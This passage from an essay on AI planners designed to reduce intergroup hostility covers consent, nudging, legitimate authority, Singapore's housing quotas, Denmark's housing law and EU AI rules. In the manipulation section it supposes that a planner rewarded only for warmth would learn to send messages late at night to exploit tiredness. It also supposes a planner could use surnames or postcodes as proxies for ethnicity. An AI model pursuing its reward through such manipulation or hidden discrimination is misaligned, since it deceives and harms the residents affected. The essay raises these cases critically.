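The same trial shows how people can consent in advance to a range of designs. Participants agreed to take part without learning which of six feeds they would get. A planner needs this kind of permission because it cannot know beforehand which design it will choose. A reader of Retraction Watch's report on the Reddit case, citing the philosopher Sissela Bok, similarly suggested that even when a particular act must be kept secret, one can ask people beforehand whether they accept that type of secret.

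It is hard to decide how wide a range of designs residents should be asked to consent to. If the range includes only a few exact designs, residents know what they are accepting, but the planner cannot find anything new, which is the main reason for using one. If it includes anything that might reduce hostility, their consent means little. Setting limits may work better than listing designs. For example, residents could agree that the program will not use false identities, change anyone's pay, or arrange more than two meetings a week without asking them again. They might still dislike some combinations that the limits allow.

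Freezing the design would remove much of the remaining uncertainty. A town could let an AI planner learn with volunteers and then derive a simple rule from it, as the DeepMind researchers did. Residents would then be agreeing to a rule that they can read and that will not change. Some residents would still refuse, and a vote or a law would have to settle whether the rule applies to them.

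## Who may design the environment, and by what authority

A town that applies a design to residents who refuse it needs authority as well as good intentions. Its strongest defence is that every environment has a design of some kind. *Nudge* (2008), the book by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein that popularised nudging, gives the example of a school cafeteria. The manager has to put the food in some order, and the order affects what children take, so the manager can only choose how to influence them. A housing office has to fill its flats by some rule, and the rule affects relations between groups even if nobody has thought about that. X's heavy weighting of replies affects how people see each other, whether or not anyone at the company meant it to.

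By this argument, no default is neutral. A company that keeps its ranking has to justify that choice as much as a company that changes it, and "we left things alone" is a poor excuse if the old ranking is known to make readers feel worse about the other side.

The fact that someone has to choose the environment does not prove that anyone has a right to use it to change people's attitudes. A teacher has to seat her pupils somewhere, but that does not entitle her to pick the seats most likely to change their religion. She could draw lots, or put the short-sighted children at the front. Either plan will affect who makes friends with whom, but she will not have chosen it for that reason. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made a similar objection to nudging in 2010. They argued that although influences are always present, deliberately using them to shape choices can still threaten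 people's control over their decisions.

Some liberals would keep public authorities out of people's attitudes. John Locke argued in 1689 that a ruler's force can make people conform outwardly but cannot make them believe. On this view, the law may require a landlord to let his flat to an immigrant but should not try to change what he thinks of her. That seems too strict, because schools openly teach children not to despise each other and few parents object. But pupils know they are being taught and can disagree, so the legitimacy of trying to change attitudes depends a good deal on the method.

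### Open incentives, hidden steering and manipulation

Suppose a council pays residents to join mixed repair teams and tells them why. They can weigh the money against their reluctance, and they can take it and keep their opinions. This is the easiest method to defend, but it is harder to defend if the council is also the landlord and offers to clear a family's rent arrears in return for joining when the family is facing eviction. The family knows the terms and the purpose, and can refuse without being worse off than if the programme did not exist. But the offer still works mainly because the family is desperate. Whether it is fair seems to depend on whether the council should have helped the family anyway, and being open about the programme doesn't settle that.

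Suppose an app sorts people into gardening groups and quietly makes sure each group includes both communities, without telling anyone anything false. Thaler and Sunstein borrow a test from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. The app's makers might easily pass, but the test is hypothetical, and members cannot object to a rule they have never heard of. Facebook's researchers published and defended their altered-feed experiment, and many users were still angry.

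Manipulation is harder to define. In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum described it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. An app might send true stories about kind neighbours from the other group, always at eleven at night, because tired people argue back less. This would be manipulation on their definition, because the timing exploits a weakness without users knowing. If the app disclosed its timing, the definition would no longer clearly apply, although the method would be the same.

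Michael Klenk, another philosopher, argued in 2022 that manipulation need not be hidden. On his account, people manipulate others when they do not care whether their method helps those others see good reasons. This fits an AI planner better. Nobody has to decide to exploit tiredness, because a planner rewarded only for warmth will settle on eleven at night if that is when warmth scores are highest. Designers can prevent this particular problem by withholding the time of day from the planner, but only if they anticipate it.

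### What authority requires

Political philosophers mostly agree that a good aim is not enough to give someone authority, and they often add four further requirements. The people subject to the power, or their representatives, must have authorised it and be able to withdraw it. The designer must give reasons that people of different faiths and parties could accept, which Rawls called public reasons, such as "fewer fights at school" rather than "God wants us united". People must be able to contest decisions before someone who can reverse them, a condition that Philip Pettit thinks separates acceptable power from domination. Finally, there must be limits on the designer's methods, including methods that a majority would welcome.

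In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar asks how such requirements apply to software platforms, which he describes as intermediaries that govern the relations between people. A state usually punishes people who disobey its rules, whereas a platform can decide who is able to reach whom, which leaves no rule to disobey. Lazar thinks we must justify what such power is for, how its holders use it and who holds it. He also argues that its holders owe explanations to the whole community, so that its members can judge whether the power is legitimate. This matters for planners that arrange contact, because a resident who learns why the program introduced him to one neighbour still cannot tell whether it keeps poor residents away from rich ones.

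By this standard, the planners in the laboratory games had little authority. In the game run by McKee and colleagues, players could refuse any link the planner suggested, but the researchers had chosen the planner's goal.

Richard Arneson has defended an opposing view, that political power is legitimate only so far as it produces better results than the alternatives. In 2003 he argued that nobody has a right to a share of power apart from its results. On this view, if an engineer could reduce hostility more than an elected council could, the engineer would have the better claim to design the town. The argument has some force, since a council can authorise a programme that makes relations worse. But it depends on designers knowing what their designs do, and few could run a trial large enough to find out. Until they can, residents' ability to object and stop the programme is also a practical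 safeguard against mistakes.

### Singapore's quotas

For decades, some states have openly used the law to mix groups. Since 1989, Singapore has limited the share of each ethnic group in every block of public housing, without forcing anyone to move out. For example, once Chinese households make up 87 per cent of a block, a Malay owner cannot sell to a Chinese buyer, as Leong (2026) explains in *Tracking Ethnic Integration Policy*. A Chinese owner still can, since that leaves the mix unchanged.

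The rule applies to every group but burdens minorities more. About three-quarters of Singaporeans are Chinese, so a Malay seller in a block at its Chinese limit loses roughly three-quarters of the possible buyers, while a Chinese seller in a block at its Malay limit loses only the Malay ones. Leong adds that the remaining buyers in Chinese areas tend to have less money, so minority owners wait longer to sell and sometimes accept far less than the market price. Chiew (2021), in *Ethnic Integration Policy for public housing*, reports that in June 2021 the opposition leader Pritam Singh called the financial burden on minorities "direct and real". In 2022 the government began buying back flats from owners in difficulty, but Leong notes that nobody has yet evaluated the scheme.

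The quotas prevent blocks that house only one group, but residents still tend to cluster. In 1989, 24.4 per cent of blocks had reached at least one ethnic limit, and by 2025 the figure was 30.8 per cent. These figures do not measure hostility, and there is no Singapore without quotas to compare them with. Leong thinks that sharing space does not always reduce prejudice, and the Hungarian seating trial also suggests this. Leong would put more effort into the quality of contact, in places such as community clubs and food markets.

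The objection in principle to ethnic housing quotas is that they restrict freedom of association, which includes living near people who share one's language or place of worship. In *Estimating Ethnic Preferences Using Ethnic Housing Quotas in Singapore*, Wong matched more than 500,000 names in the phone book to ethnic groups and found that every group wants some neighbours of its own, but only up to a point. The quota is a loss for people who have fewer such neighbours than they want. Spreading a minority evenly also weakens it politically, because a group that makes up 15 per cent of every district has a majority in none of them.

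The best reply comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. When people move house, they change the neighbourhood for those who stay, which may prompt others to leave. People with mild preferences can therefore end up more segregated than any of them wanted, and a quota may give them a mix that they could not reach by moving one at a time. Wong's estimates support the policy only in part, since only about one-third of neighbourhoods under the quotas were close to the best mix for residents.

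### Denmark's housing law

Denmark chose a harsher method. A 2018 law applies to public housing areas with at least 1,000 residents and social problems such as unemployment and crime. If "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have also made up more than half of the residents for five years, the area must reduce its share of public family housing. "Western" covers the European Union and a list of other countries that includes Australia and the United States. According to López Zurita's *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* (2026), the target for public family housing is 40 per cent, and landlords usually reach it by demolishing or converting buildings and ending the leases. They do not consider origin when deciding which tenants must leave.

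Tenants argued that this was ethnic discrimination, and a Danish court referred the question to the EU's highest court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a press release on the judgment, defines direct discrimination as treating people worse because of their ethnic origin. Country of birth alone does not establish a person's ethnicity, but a category can be tied to ethnic origin even if it covers many ethnic groups. The documents that politicians wrote while preparing the law can be evidence of such a tie. Tenants could count as treated worse if they face a higher risk of losing their homes than people in similarly poor areas with fewer immigrants.

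Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts some ethnic groups at a particular disadvantage. A state can justify such a rule if the rule pursues a public aim, such as social cohesion, by proportionate means. The EU court left the final decision to the Danish courts. They would have to ask whether the law respects people's homes and whether it pursues cohesion consistently, given that it leaves out equally deprived areas with fewer non-Western residents.

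On 23 November 2026, Denmark's Supreme Court ruled against tenants in a separate case from Helsingør, north of Copenhagen, where a housing association had ended 91 leases. The Jerusalem Post's *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration* reports that the judges considered the criterion neutral and not a measure of ethnic origin, and found no evidence that the evictions had disadvantaged particular ethnic groups. Frederik Waage, a law professor, said the EU ruling had left Danish courts some leeway and they were taking full advantage of it. The tenants' lawyer thought the judges had looked more at the wording of the law than at what happened in practice.

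His criticism seems fair on the risk of eviction. If origin helped to select the area, choosing tenants within it without regard to origin does not make the law neutral. But the judges also had to decide whether "non-Western" is an ethnic category, and people from Nigeria, Vietnam and Syria share neither a language nor a religion. The EU court had said that a mixed category does not rule out discrimination, which left the judges room to decide either way.

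The Helsingør case also shows that an official target can be met without achieving its purpose. The area left the government's list in December 2021 because fewer than 1,000 people lived there, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Højesteret* (2026). Moving people out is enough to achieve that, whether or not the groups get on better. Nationally, the number of listed areas fell from five to four this year, and politicians welcomed this as a success. Gammelgaard's *Ekspert advarer mod dansk parallelsamfundslov* (2026) also reports that more than a thousand residents of Mjølnerparken, a Copenhagen estate, have had to move.

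The best evidence on effects comes from an earlier programme, from 2010, which combined some demolition with social work, policing and money for improvements in 26 areas. Damm, Hassani and Sørensen (2025), in *Place-Based Policies in Deprived Neighbourhoods*, compared these areas with similar ones outside the programme. Existing residents' yearly chance of a criminal conviction was 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points lower in the programme areas, or about one fewer convicted person for every 560 to 670 residents. The share of non-Western residents did not change. Fafo's *Parallel societies in Scandinavia* likewise concludes that area programmes in the region can improve living conditions but do not reduce segregation. Damm and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's feelings about other groups changed.

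Singapore and Denmark both meet the first two requirements reasonably well, because legislators authorised the policies and gave public reasons for them. They differ most on limits: Singapore restricts whom an owner may sell to, while Denmark ends leases and breaks up existing neighbourhoods. Danish tenants could take their case to the country's highest court, but the housing association had told them to leave in January 2020, and a ruling almost seven years later can do little for a household that has already moved. A planner could reassign people every week, so whoever runs it would need to give them a way to object before each change takes effect.

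A planner could also make discrimination harder to prove. The EU court allowed judges to look for a law's purpose in its preparatory documents, but a trained network has no such documents. The network could learn to use surnames or postcodes in place of ethnic origin, and Wong's study showed that names in a phone book can reveal ethnicity.

### A planner trained on votes

One response to the problem of authority is to let the people subject to a planner choose its aim. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and Summerfield, 2022) describes a DeepMind planner that learned from votes. Four players each received coins every round and decided how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent. One player always got 10 coins, while the other three got the same or less. The planner then divided the fund.

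The team trained the planner on simulated players who imitated the choices and votes of real ones. New groups of people then played under the planner and under a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. A rule with three of the four votes had a 75 per cent chance of governing the final rounds. The planner won 66 per cent of votes against equal shares, 61 per cent against payment in proportion to coins contributed, and 55 per cent against payment in proportion to the share of their own coins that players gave. It mostly rewarded people for giving a large share of what they had, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half.

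The votes also show who decided. These are the planner's shares when one player had 10 coins and the other three had 2 each:

| Rival rule | Poorer players | Richer player | All players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 67% | 27% | 57% |
| Payment by coins contributed | 81% | 20% | 66% |
| Payment by share of own coins contributed | 41% | 61% | 46% |

The planner easily won the vote against a scheme that paid players according to the coins they contributed, although four in five of the richer players voted against the planner. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour majorities over minorities. They consider this less serious in their game because, when the issue is wealth, the disadvantaged usually outnumber the advantaged.

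In a divided town the smaller group is often the disadvantaged one. Suppose the majority makes up 80 per cent of residents, and 65 per cent of the majority and 10 per cent of the minority support a design. The design wins with 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 10 = 54 per cent of the vote, although nine in ten of the minority reject it. A planner trained on votes would gain four times as much from pleasing one per cent of the majority as from pleasing one per cent of the minority.

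Koster and colleagues suggest changing the planner's score to protect minorities, much as laws do. One way is to score each design by its support in the less favourable group, as the bridging feeds did with posts. The design above would then score 10. But this gives each group something close to a veto, and a bloc that wants the quarrel to continue could use it against every proposal. It also fixes the groups in place, because someone has to decide who belongs to which, and people with a parent from each side may fit neither.

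Koster and colleagues also trained a planner on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players had unequal coins, it paid out mainly to the three poorer ones. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and everybody lost out. Real players preferred the planner trained on human behaviour, by 57 to 43 per cent. They also preferred it to human referees who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote. However, the players did not know which referee was a person, so these votes do not show that people would accept a planner they knew was an AI. Koster and colleagues write that their results do not support "AI government", and would leave policy decisions to elected people.

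Putting the planner's aim to a vote would still be better than letting engineers choose it alone. But the vote would not settle how far the planner may go in pursuing that aim, since a majority can also vote for manipulation.

### What European law allows

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It can apply even if the provider does not intend the harm.

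The harm condition leaves some well-meaning manipulation outside the ban. The app that sends touching stories late at night may well be manipulative, but becoming fonder of one's neighbours is hardly a significant harm. The ban would apply more readily if, for example, the app persuaded people to give up a legal claim against the council. The AI Act therefore prohibits some of the worst designs but does not settle who is entitled to make the others. It also bans most systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, so an employer could not normally train a planner with software that reads hostility from workers' faces.

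The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings in plain language. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version of each ranking that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests.

This option lets users leave a personalised feed but gives them no say in how it is arranged. Someone who switches still appears in feeds that the platform arranges for other people, and those feeds affect how strangers treat her. Meta's experiments with chronological feeds suggest that switching may not reduce hostility either. The rule does allow a calmer feed, however, because a platform can demote insults for all readers without profiling any of them.

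Arranging contact between groups is harder without personal data, because the planner must know who belongs to which group. EU data protection law generally forbids using data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, with exceptions such as explicit consent. A town could ask volunteers for consent, but a platform with millions of users would have trouble getting it from everyone.

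EU law comes closest to authorising anyone to reduce hostility in the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services pose, including to civic discourse, and to take reasonable steps against them. The steps it lists include changing how platforms rank content. Outside auditors check whether platforms comply, and the European Commission can fine those that do not. But platforms normally choose the remedy themselves, and their users have no vote on it.
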